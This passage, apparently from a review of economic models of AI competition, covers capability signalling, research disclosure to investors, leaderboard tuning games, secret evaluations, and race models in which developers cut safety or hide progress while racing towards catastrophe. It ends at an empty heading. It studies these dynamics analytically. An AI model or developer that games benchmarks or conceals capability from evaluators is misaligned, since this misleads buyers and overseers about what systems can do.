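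*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) applies the same logic to the stock market. Managers pass up good investments to make current earnings look better. Investors correctly expect this and discount the earnings, and managers keep doing it because investors would discount their earnings even if they stopped. An AI developer in this position might cut safety work or long-term capability research. The formal model does not determine which, so it supports the claim that safety suffers only if safety work is what gets cut. Safety work would be an obvious candidate if its benefits came late and the audience could not see them.

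The career motives Holmström described can also do good. If Aster could gain 6 points with fewer resources by improving the underlying system than by tuning, the same reward would lead it to build a better system, and capability would advance faster. A reward for high scores can therefore produce inflated scores or real progress, depending largely on which takes fewer resources.

A company with a secure reputation may be able to avoid costly displays of capability. In the formal model in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026), firms hit by a temporary setback cut investment to boost their earnings and look strong, while firms with strong fundamentals have no need to. By analogy, the leading AI developer might skip a benchmark without anyone thinking less of it. That would work only if the audience had other evidence of its strength, and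 such evidence goes out of date quickly because AI models are replaced so often.

### Showing research to investors

A company that needs money for research has to convince investors that the research is good, and what convinces investors may also help rivals. An early version of Bhattacharya and Ritter's *Innovation and Communication* (1980) describes a firm about to sell shares. If it keeps its discovery secret, the shares sell for less than they are worth, but it can't tell potential investors without also telling potential competitors. The 1983 version places such firms in a research race, where what one firm reveals affects how likely the others are to succeed and how soon, and the firm chooses to reveal only part of its discovery.

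A numerical example shows how much a firm might sacrifice. Suppose a company needs to raise 60. Once funded, it will be worth 200 if its research is good and 100 if it isn't, and investors think the two equally likely, so they value it at 150 and ask for 40% of the shares. If the research is in fact good, the owners are left with 60% of 200, or 120. Suppose instead that they can prove the research is good, but rivals learn enough from the proof to reduce the company's value to 185. Investors then put in 60 for shares worth 60, and the owners keep 125. The owners gain from disclosure as long as it reduces the company's value by less than 20.

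The sacrifice can become much larger once disclosure is normal. If investors expect every good company to disclose, they will value a silent one at 100 and ask for 60% of its shares. The owners of a good company that stays silent keep 80, so they would rather disclose even if disclosure cost the company nearly 60. When some companies disclose, the rest face pressure to do the same, and the knowledge spreads. Capability could then advance faster across an industry without any company spending more on research.

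Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim (2024), in *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure*, tested whether firms use scientific papers to reach investors. When a brokerage closes or merges with another, fewer analysts follow the firms it covered, for reasons that have little to do with the firms themselves. They studied 43 such events between 2000 and 2010, which affected 760 American firms active in research. Compared with unaffected firms, these firms published 10.5% to 12.6% more papers. The increase reached 23.5% among firms short of money but was statistically insignificant among firms with plenty of it. It was also small and insignificant where rivals had a lot to gain from the information, as the theory implies.

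The firms displayed more of their research, but their research spending and patenting did not measurably change. This fits the first of the three claims about an AI race but not the second. However, the firms were under pressure because they had lost attention, not because a rival had succeeded.

A rival's success may even make firms disclose less. In *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, Kao (2025) found that drug companies became less likely to report their clinical trial results after a competitor's drug won approval. Google did something similar in AI. According to IESE's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* (2023), Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in May 2023 that OpenAI had used Google's published discoveries to create ChatGPT, and that Google would now keep its findings in-house until the resulting products were on the market.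 Google could fund its research from its own profits, so it had little to gain from better terms with investors and a good deal to lose from publishing its findings.

Theorists have found other reasons for firms to hold back information. Anton and Yao (2004) explain why firms are likely to keep their more important inventions more secret. In *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, Jansen (2005) weighs two effects of disclosure on a competitor. Learning that the firm is efficient discourages the competitor, but the competitor can also copy part of what the firm reveals.

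Two parts of this model fit an AI developer that publishes a result shortly before raising money. The first is the need for money. Anthropic's commitments for chips and servers are so large that it has to care about its share price. The second is the gap between what the company knows and what investors know, although a developer raising money privately can show its work to a few investors under a confidentiality agreement, so it doesn't need a public display.

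The model fits least well where it links convincing investors to helping rivals. A benchmark score or a computer-checked proof shows that a system can do something without showing how the developer built it. Alpöge published millions of lines of proof but withheld his prompts and his computing budget. Rivals still learn from a result alone that something is possible and worth attempting, but Google gave away much more in its papers. In the numerical example, the loss from disclosure might be 2 or 3 instead of 15, and the fear of helping competitors would hardly restrain the developer. The Riemann proof came too late for Anthropic's first share sale but could still improve the terms of a later one.

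### When the display requires the capability

In Spence's example, education is purely a signal because it doesn't make graduates more productive. An AI developer, however, often has to build a capability before it can display it convincingly. Customers can use what it builds, so the spending isn't wasted in Spence's sense. But more impressive displays then require more capable systems, with whatever risks those carry.

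Spence remarked that education need not be useless, and that if it is too productive for its cost, everyone will invest heavily and it may no longer work as a signal. Extending his numbers shows where this happens. Suppose each unit of display also adds g to the value of the developer's product, and customers pay for that. With g at 0.25, a unit costs a weak developer 0.75 after the extra revenue and a strong one 0.25, and the smallest display that separates the two rises from 1 to 1.33. With g at 0.5, that display rises to 2, and a strong developer gets back everything it spends. Above 0.5, a strong developer profits from each further unit even if no one doubts its quality, so signalling no longer determines how much it displays. Above 1, the same is true of a weak developer.

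Halving the costs left spending unchanged in the original example, but it can now remove the limit on how much a developer builds. At g = 0.3, a strong developer that pays 0.5 per unit loses 0.2 on each, so it builds only enough to convince its audience. If the unit cost falls to 0.25, it earns 0.05 on each and has no reason to stop. The limit disappears because the model, like the equations for peacocks' tails, treats costs and benefits as proportional to size. In practice, further capability would presumably cost more at some point, or customers would pay less for it.

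Other assumptions fit AI poorly too. Spence limited his theory to senders who, like job seekers, are numerous and rarely in the market, and so have no reputation to protect. Frontier developers are few and make announcements all the time. Audiences can punish a false claim by ignoring the next one, so they may believe announcements from a developer with a good record, which reduces the need for costly displays. On the other hand, a display of an AI model's abilities becomes outdated when the next models come out, whereas a degree lasts for a career. A developer has to spend its 0.5 again with each generation, so its yearly spending rises if generations get shorter, even if each display costs the same. Audiences may also lack the time to find out how good one generation was before they have to judge the next, so their beliefs may never settle into the kind of equilibrium Spence described.

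The least that a strong developer must spend on a pure display to convince its audience is bounded if the reward for being thought strong is bounded and weaker developers continue to face higher costs. Without that difference in costs, the display convinces nobody. The size of the display is bounded only if the weaker developers' cost per unit stops falling. When the display requires the capability, growth stops only when the next increase would cost the developer more than it would bring in from customers, investors and others who reward it. The developer counts harm to the public in that decision only if someone makes it pay for the harm.

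## Models of competition on leaderboards

In the signal-jamming example, buyers valued Aster's system a little more for every point it gained on a benchmark. But many people who consult a leaderboard look mainly at the rankings. An extra point is then worth a great deal to a developer, but only if it moves the developer past a rival.

### The leaderboard game

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes this competition mathematically. Each developer has an AI model with some level of general ability, which the other developers know but the leaderboard's organizer doesn't. Each developer decides how much benchmark-specific tuning to do, and the organizer ranks the AI models by score. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its tuning.

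The results depend on a few assumptions about scores and costs. With equal tuning, the more capable AI model scores higher. Each additional unit of tuning raises the score by less than the last and costs at least as much. A weaker AI model needs more tuning than a stronger one to reach the same score, and this gap never shrinks as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues look for a pure-strategy equilibrium, one in which every developer makes a definite choice and doesn't randomize. They prove that scores in such an equilibrium must follow ability, so the weakest developer comes last. It would get the last-place reward anyway, so it doesn't tune. The second weakest stays ahead of an untuned weaker rival without any tuning of its own, so it doesn't tune either, and the same reasoning continues up to the top. The only possible pure-strategy equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody tunes.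 It exists exactly when, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking,

cost of overtaking ≥ reward for the higher rank − reward for the lower rank

If a single pair fails this condition, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. The theorem shows that large gaps between rewards cause this, although the paper earlier attributes it to rewards that are too flat. Checking neighbours is enough because, under these assumptions, a jump of two places takes at least as much effort as the two single steps together.

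Suppose a third company, Cedar, joins Aster and Birch. Without tuning, Aster's AI model scores 80, Birch's 77 and Cedar's 68. Scores are whole numbers, each added point costs 1, and the more capable AI model wins a tie. Birch therefore needs 4 points to overtake Aster, and Cedar needs 10 to overtake Birch. The table shows four ways to divide total rewards of 20.

| Rewards for 1st, 2nd, 3rd | Birch's gain from overtaking Aster (cost 4) | Cedar's gain from overtaking Birch (cost 10) | Equilibrium without tuning? |
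|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0 | 20 | 0 | No |
| 12, 5, 3 | 7 | 2 | No |
| 9, 9, 2 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| 8, 7, 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

A steep drop in rewards does no harm when the competitors are far apart. If first and second place both pay 9 and third pays 2, Cedar would gain 7 by moving up from third place but would have to spend 10 to do so. If Cedar's AI model scored 75 instead of 68, it could overtake Birch for 3, and the same rewards would make tuning worthwhile. Scores bunch together like this on benchmarks where nearly all AI models do very well and on benchmarks so hard that they all do badly.

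With rewards of 12, 5 and 3 for the top three places, the competition repeats in a cycle. Birch adds 4 points and leads with 81. Aster adds 1, ties at 81 and retakes first place. Birch goes to 82 and then 83, and Aster matches it each time. To lead again, Birch would have to add 7 points in total, and the effort would cancel out the extra reward for first place over second, so it gives up tuning. Aster no longer needs its 3 extra points and leaves them out of its next release, which gives Birch a reason to start again.

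### Does the lack of an equilibrium mean an arms race?

Chen and colleagues call this an arms race. The term suggests that spending keeps rising, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Economists have long studied a similar contest, the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. They have used it to model lobbying, political campaigns and research races.

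Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out all the equilibria of this auction in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. Suppose Aster and Birch both value the prize at 10. No pair of fixed bids is stable, because the lower bidder would either bid slightly more than its rival or drop to zero, and if it dropped to zero, the rival would lower its own bid. But both can choose a bid at random between 0 and 10. A bid of 6 then wins 60% of the time and brings in 6 on average, which equals the amount bid. The same is true of every other bid up to 10, so neither company gains by changing its behaviour. Each spends 5 on average, so together they spend an average of 10, the value of the prize. The average total stays at 10 however many more bidders join, if they also value the prize at 10.

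Bidders' total spending can exceed the value of the prize in a particular contest. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculated in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that this happens half the time with two bidders and 44% of the time with a very large number. So if AI developers together spend more on one leaderboard than it could repay, that alone does not show that their spending is escalating uncontrollably.

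Bidders spend less in total when they value the prize unequally. If it is worth 10 to Aster and 6 to Birch, Birch stays out 40% of the time and their combined spending falls to an average of 4.8.

These figures don't apply directly to a leaderboard, where second place usually earns a reward too. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* points out that all-pay auctions with several unequal prizes are much harder to analyse, but the example with rewards of 12, 5 and 3 is small enough to solve. In one equilibrium, Aster and Birch each leave their AI model untuned with probability 4/7. Otherwise Aster adds 1, 2 or 3 points and Birch adds 4, 5 or 6, with each number equally likely. Cedar never tunes. Competition here does more damage to the ranking than to the companies' budgets. Aster and Birch together spend 3 on average, a small part of the total rewards of 20, but Birch finishes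 first about 31% of the time with the weaker AI model.

Whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists also depends on how much the developers know about each other. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) studies bidders who know how much the prize is worth to each other, and who randomize their bids in equilibrium. It contrasts them with bidders in earlier work who lack that information and don't randomize. In the contest that Hoppe and colleagues analysed, each participant likewise knew only its own quality and didn't randomize its spending. Frontier developers are probably somewhere in between, because they can test each other's released AI models but not the ones still in development.

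Another crucial assumption is that a developer gains the whole reward for a higher rank as soon as its score passes a rival's. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume instead that developers care about their win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that their AI model wins. If overtaking Aster by a point raised Birch's win rate from 50% to 51%, and each percentage point were worth 0.07, Birch would gain 0.07. Under the rank rewards of 12, 5 and 3, it would gain 7. Raman and colleagues prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists when investment brings sharply diminishing returns.

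Chance may weaken the effect of rank in a similar way. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), public leaderboards rank noisy estimates, so a high position partly reflects luck in the choice of test questions. With this noise, one more point of tuning raises Birch's chance of first place but doesn't guarantee it. Chen and colleagues leave such noise to later work.

In the win-rate version, investment improves the AI models themselves, so this version is relevant to whether capability advances faster as well as whether displays escalate. No developer would spend more in a round than a perfect win rate is worth. But developers keep what they have built and invest again in the next round, so this limit on spending per round does not cap capability.

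### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues propose that the organizer train every AI model on the same small amount of benchmark-specific data before scoring it, a procedure they call tune-before-test. Because tuning has diminishing returns, any further gain would then cost more. Suppose the common training raised all three companies' scores equally but tripled the cost of each additional point. Under rewards of 12, 5 and 3, Birch would have to spend 12 to overtake Aster but would gain only 7 in rewards, and no company would tune. If the winner took all 20, Birch would still tune, so the organizer would have to train the AI models for longer.

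Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, using size as a stand-in for ability, and fitted a curve to each model's scores. The curves imply that 18 extra steps on one model would be enough to change the ranking without common tuning, but that it would take 384,668 if all the models had first been tuned for 3,000 steps.

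The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The longest training run had 3,000 steps, so the larger number comes from extrapolating the curves to about 128 times that length. The five models also differ a lot in ability. On some other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, smaller models never caught up with larger ones even with further training, so there was no incentive to tune. Chen and colleagues reply that competing developers' AI models are closer in ability than these. That is plausible, but overtaking would then take fewer steps than the experiment suggests.

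The procedure also has practical drawbacks. The organizer needs computing power to train every entry, and a developer that keeps its AI model closed would have to let an outsider train it. The resulting ranking mixes what an AI model could already do with how well it learns from a little extra training.

If the remedy stopped all tuning, first place would still bring a larger reward than second, and developers could reach it only by building a more capable AI model. Chen and colleagues treat capability as fixed, so their equations don't show how developers would respond. The earlier reasoning about Holmström's managers suggests that making tuning harder would shift some effort towards real improvement. Buyers would get more accurate scores, but capability might advance faster.

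### Tests that developers cannot see in advance

An organizer can also make tuning harder by keeping the test secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an evaluator who wants an AI model to do well on every task that matters to society but knows of only some of those tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer trains for the listed tasks and neglects the rest. The evaluator can instead keep the list private and draw tasks from it at random.

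For example, suppose that coding, mathematics, medicine and law matter equally, but the evaluator has tests only for coding and mathematics. A developer that knows this trains only for those two, while one that thinks all four are equally likely to be tested also trains for medicine and law. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is small when the developer's beliefs about the test are close to the tasks' real importance. The method therefore relies on a well-informed developer that overestimates what the evaluator knows.

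Repeated use wears this advantage away. After many rounds with no question about medicine or law, the developer concludes that none will come and stops training for them. Suppose that there are F relevant tasks, that the evaluator reveals k of them in each round, and that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters. After t rounds, the upper limit on society's loss is proportional to

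kt / (kt + F)

With 400 relevant tasks, this fraction reaches one half after 40 rounds if 10 tasks are revealed per round, and after 10 rounds if 40 are revealed.

When a leaderboard reveals fewer tasks in each round, developers learn more slowly what to train for, but each score is less reliable. Quadrupling the number of tasks in a round roughly halves the random error in a score. Luck also tends to inflate the winner's score, and according to *SOTA or Luck?*, halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

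The evaluator can repair the damage by continually changing the mix of tasks to match what matters in practice, using complaints and incident reports to find gaps. Developers that learn the test then learn priorities closer to the right ones. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks derived from a real benchmark, 90 of which the evaluator knew at the start. Without corrections, the loss kept growing. When the evaluator replaced a tenth of its mix each round, the loss rose at first and then declined. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, as many benchmarks do.

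These equations include only one developer, so they don't show whether private tests would reduce competition for rank. They probably would to some extent. Birch could gain 4 points with little effort if it knew which questions to expect, but without that knowledge it would have to tune for many subjects, which would make overtaking Aster harder.

### A simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds rivals, customers and investors in a computer simulation. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Meanwhile, an evaluator introduces 13 benchmarks, a regulator responds to accidents, and investors fund developers based partly on their scores. Each AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. Every month, each developer divides its budget between research, safety and product work. It doesn't know exactly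 how much each benchmark rewards each ability, so it has to infer this from its scores. Language models make the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator in some runs, and simple rules do in others.

Dave and colleagues measured the gap between an AI model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark best matched. They compared a market in which all tests were public with one in which all were private. In the runs with language models, private testing narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap in all ten runs on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The rule-based runs gave the same result on every benchmark except one.

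The gaps widened because the private tests weighted abilities slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose an AI model scores 80 for reasoning and 60 for medical knowledge, and doctors care mostly about knowledge. The model would score 66 on a public test that gives knowledge 70% of the weight. It would score 70 on a private test that weights the two equally, though it is no more useful to doctors. Something similar happened with clinical reasoning. The benchmarks as a whole gave more weight to reasoning than to knowledge, so developers had become stronger at reasoning, and the private test happened to give reasoning more weight than the public one did.

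Several checks support this explanation. When Dave and colleagues made the tests private without changing the mix of abilities, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, the change in scoring accounted for at least 93% of the effect, and privacy had almost no detectable influence on what the developers built. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how private tests measure ability than about how they change incentives. The simulated developers also had no instructions to try to beat the private tests, though real developers might try.

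Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, not predictions, because the results depend on the benchmark weights and customer needs they chose. When they included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When they counted only customers who cared most about safety, the gap switched between narrowing and widening on 4 of the 13 benchmarks.

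The simulation doesn't settle whether displays of capability drive an escalating race. Its investors draw on fixed pools of money, so it can't show whether bigger displays would attract ever more capital. Late in a run, the benchmarks gave safety less weight than customers did, which could lead developers to neglect safety. But this imbalance was built into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real leaderboards underweight safety.

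### When the tuning stops

A leaderboard can start or stop meeting the condition for an equilibrium without tuning even if its rules stay the same. With rewards of 8, 7 and 5, Birch would have to spend 4 to gain 1, so it doesn't tune. If all the rewards grew fivefold, it would gain 5 and start tuning. It would also start tuning if the cost of tuning fell to a fifth, or if its AI model improved to match Aster's and a single point cost less than 1.

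Competitors have moved closer together on Arena, a real leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-place AI model shrank by 53%, and its advantage over the fiftieth-place one by 66%. This probably makes overtaking cheaper, but nobody has measured the cost of overtaking or the reward for a higher rank, so the data don't show whether the condition holds.

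Even when it fails, the rewards limit spending. A developer that doesn't tune receives at least the reward for last place, so in equilibrium no developer does worse than that on average. Average total spending on tuning therefore can't exceed the sum of the differences between each higher reward and the last-place reward. With rewards of 12, 5 and 3, the limit is 9 + 2 = 11, well above the 3 that Aster and Birch spend. Real contestants may spend more than such a limit. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) lists enjoyment of winning, systematic mistakes and impulsivity among researchers' explanations for excessive spending.

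Tuning stays at zero if, for every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher rank adds to the reward. If this condition fails for some pair, average spending on tuning in each round is still bounded as long as the rewards are. Neither limit applies to a developer that climbs the leaderboard by building a more capable AI model.

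## Models of races between AI developers

A developer that climbs a leaderboard by building a better AI model is in a research race. Economists have analysed such races mathematically since the late 1970s, usually with a patent as the prize for the firm that makes the discovery first. AI developers may also share a danger that firms in a patent race don't, because one developer's haste could cause a disaster that ruins them all. Researchers have used several formal models to study whether that shared danger would make developers slow down or stop.

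### When the laggard gives up

In the earliest formal models of patent races, each firm decided once how much to spend on research. In later models, firms could watch each other's progress and respond to it. Economists used these later models to study how firms leapfrog each other, try to act before their rivals, and become discouraged when they fall behind (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

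Suppose the first developer to finish a new system wins a prize of 10. In each round, a developer can take one step towards finishing at a cost of 1, or two steps at a cost of 3. Two developers, Aster and Birch, each need two more steps. If both take one step per round, they finish together after two rounds with an even chance of the prize, so each gets 3 on average after costs. If only one takes two steps at once, it finishes first and gets 7. Both therefore take two steps at once, and each gets 2 on average.

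If Birch needs six steps instead of two, it will take at least three rounds even if it sprints, while Aster needs only two at the normal pace, so Birch gives up and Aster has no reason to hurry. A display of capability would therefore slow the race if it revealed a gap this large, but would set off a sprint if it revealed a tie.

Discouragement is probably a weak brake on frontier developers. They overtake each other often, and a developer in second place still has paying customers.

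### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds safety to a formal model of a race. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus its safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works without causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

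Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum ability of 2. Aster's ability happens to be 1.5 and Birch's 1.2. What they do depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any team's ability, including its own, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.
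- If each knows only its own ability, each chooses a safety level equal to half of it. Aster wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%.
- If both know both abilities, Aster's safety level drops to 0.3, and the risk is 70%. At any higher level, Birch could overtake Aster and still keep some safety of its own. At 0.3, Aster scores 1.2, which Birch could match only by giving up safety altogether and making a disaster certain.

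The extra knowledge is harmful here because the teams are close in ability. If Birch's ability were only 0.4 and Aster knew this, Aster would choose full safety, because it would be too far ahead to need any risk. If Aster knew only its own ability, it would still run the 25% risk. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to average the risk over all the abilities that chance might produce.

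| Teams, enmity, maximum ability | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they know no team's ability, including their own. Whether knowing only their own ability is less safe than knowing everyone's depends on the parameter values, as the last row shows.

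This formal model supports only one of the three claims about an AI race, that safety suffers. Ability is fixed in the model, so competition can't make it grow faster. The results also rest on two strong assumptions, one of which is that, at the highest enmity, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets a disaster be worse than losing. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Evenly matched states are the most likely to race, but if a catastrophe would be bad enough for them, each prefers to pause out of self-interest. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake it.

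The other strong assumption is that even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced it with a chance of winning that rises with the lead. They found that more decisive races, in which this chance rises more steeply, are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then produces a large increase in the chance of winning.

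Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of everyone's ability is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the paper's main numerical example, where abilities lie between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only if decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, and those who learn that they are close have less to gain from doing so. Commercial AI looks like a less decisive race, because customers can switch to whichever system is currently best. That could change if an early lead let a developer use its AI to pull further ahead.

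Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War, two of which involve displays. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the United States would give up, but it built missiles faster, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, a satellite launched the same year as the boast, was a real achievement. President Eisenhower responded by giving priority to the delayed American programme, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

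Emery-Xu and colleagues give a different explanation for each Soviet case. The boast left the Americans unsure of Soviet strength and afraid that they were far behind, while Sputnik showed that the two countries were close. These are single cases chosen to illustrate a theory, so they don't test it. Still, the empty display and the real one both spurred the Americans on.

### Where the frontier stops

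In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let capability itself advance, so their results apply to how far a race goes. Two developers start at the same level and advance at the same constant speed until they decide to stop, which each can do only once. A developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced technology determines the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both developers' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

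Suppose that a unit of progress takes one unit of time and raises a developer's profit by 20%, and that the hazard rises by one percentage point with each unit. At level 15, a developer that goes a little further increases its future profits at a rate of 20% and risks losing them at a rate of 15%, so it continues. At level t the hazard is 0.01t, and the gain and the risk are equal when

0.20 = 0.01t

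so both developers stop at 20.

Aster and Birch can each stop without fearing that the other will carry on. If Aster stops at 20, it knows that Birch will see this at once and have no reason to go further alone, because each additional step would risk more than it earned.

For a broad class of profits and hazards, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a developer would stop if it were a monopolist, with a rival that never started. The upper limit is where a developer would stop if it always assumed that its rival's technology was frozen at the current level. The limits coincide in the example because a unit of progress adds 20% to a developer's profit however advanced its rival is.

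The upper and lower limits separate when profits depend on who is ahead. In one of the paper's examples, each developer's profit is a share of a prize that grows with its own technology, and the more advanced developer gets the larger share. Suppose a unit of progress still raises the prize by 20%, but also raises a developer's share by 10% when the two are level. The upper limit moves from 20 to 30, where the hazard equals the combined gain of 30%, while the lower limit stays just above 20. If a unit of progress raised the share by 20% instead, the upper limit would be 40. Bigger rewards for being ahead can therefore lead developers to advance further, but they still stop at some point as long as the hazard keeps rising. If the hazard levelled off below 20%, they would never stop.

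The stopping point is also worse for the developers than one they could agree on. Suppose that each unit of a rival's progress reduces a developer's profit by 10%. When both advance together, their profits grow by only 10% per unit, and both would be better off stopping at 10. Because they compete, they continue to 20, even though each can see exactly what the other is doing.

### When stopping is hard to see or to trust

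Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that learn of a rival's decision to stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the developer that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough on average, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

The detection delay needed to sustain a race varies a great deal. In the paper's numerical example, the hazard has reached 1, so disaster is on average one unit of time away. A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50%, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%. The developers discount future profits at 10% per unit of time. Racing forever is then self-enforcing only if detection takes more than 15 units on average, which is 15 times the expected wait for disaster. Developers this patient have so much to lose that stopping alone is worthwhile even if detection is very slow.

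The same formula gives a much stricter result for impatient developers who face a smaller hazard. If their discount rate is 50%, the hazard is 0.6 and they lose only 5% from a rival's progress, racing forever is self-enforcing once detection takes longer than 0.6 units of time. At that hazard, disaster occurs after about 1.7 units on average.

Fast detection restores the limit, but both developers overshoot it somewhat because each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is of the same order as the detection delay.

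Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each developer thinks the other might be irrational and never stop. Two rational developers could then stop together on a date both expect, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes it less risky to stop first, but it also means that a developer loses less by continuing past the expected date until it has proof that the other has stopped.

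The table applies the paper's formulas to the patient developers with a hazard of 1. The percentages are each developer's probability that its rival is rational.

| Average detection delay | Racing forever is certain below | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1.25 | 11% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |

Two developers that give each other a 10% chance of being rational can stop together when detection takes 2 units of time on average. When it takes 1.25, they can't, and they race until disaster. When it takes 0.5, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, although the two may still fail to stop. Faster detection can therefore make things worse if it isn't fast enough. These thresholds are low because disaster is so close in the example, and they don't show how much trust real developers would need.

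### Slowing down instead of stopping

A real developer that pauses can start again, and most proposals for restraint ask developers to slow down rather than stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both possibilities. Two developers each choose how fast to advance capability, and can change that speed at any time, from zero up to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger while capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, there is a risk of a catastrophe that would end both developers' profits. Pacing in this model means keeping capability level with safety.

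Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, and each unit of progress raises a developer's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. The hazard, for simplicity, is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Three cases follow:

- **Below 0.5**, pacing can't last. When both developers advance, profits grow at a rate of 1 per unit of progress, so pacing at half speed gives up growth of 0.5. That is more than the danger costs them, and either would do better to race.
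- **Between 0.5 and 1**, pacing and racing are both equilibria. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each developer and racing 0.34. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, because slowing down does little good if the rival keeps racing.
- **Above 1**, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. By slowing down alone, a leading developer gives up growth of 1, half of the 2 it gets from its own progress. The hazard now exceeds that, so the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

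Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because developers that match its speed give up less growth. If safety advanced at nine tenths of the maximum speed, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But the formal model treats the speed of safety research as given, so it doesn't cover whether competition would take staff and money away from that research, which is one way safety could suffer.

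In the middle case, each developer keeps to the slower pace because its rival would otherwise start racing. This threat is weaker if developers can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its developer releases it, after a fixed lag. A developer that cheats can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead before its rival responds. The table shows how long the lag can be before a developer benefits from cheating, calculated from their equations with the same numbers.

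| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing isn't possible at any lag |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a developer that cheated would gain a lead of about 0.3 units, enough to raise its profit by 84%. With any longer lag, cheating would be worthwhile despite the race that followed. Even with a short lag, pacing is possible but not certain, because joint racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers commit to revealing internal progress before release, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as the research group METR.

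The equations assume that both developers know how far safety research has progressed and how large the hazard is beyond that point. Nobody can currently measure either, so two developers that both wanted to pace might still disagree about whether they were already going too fast.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

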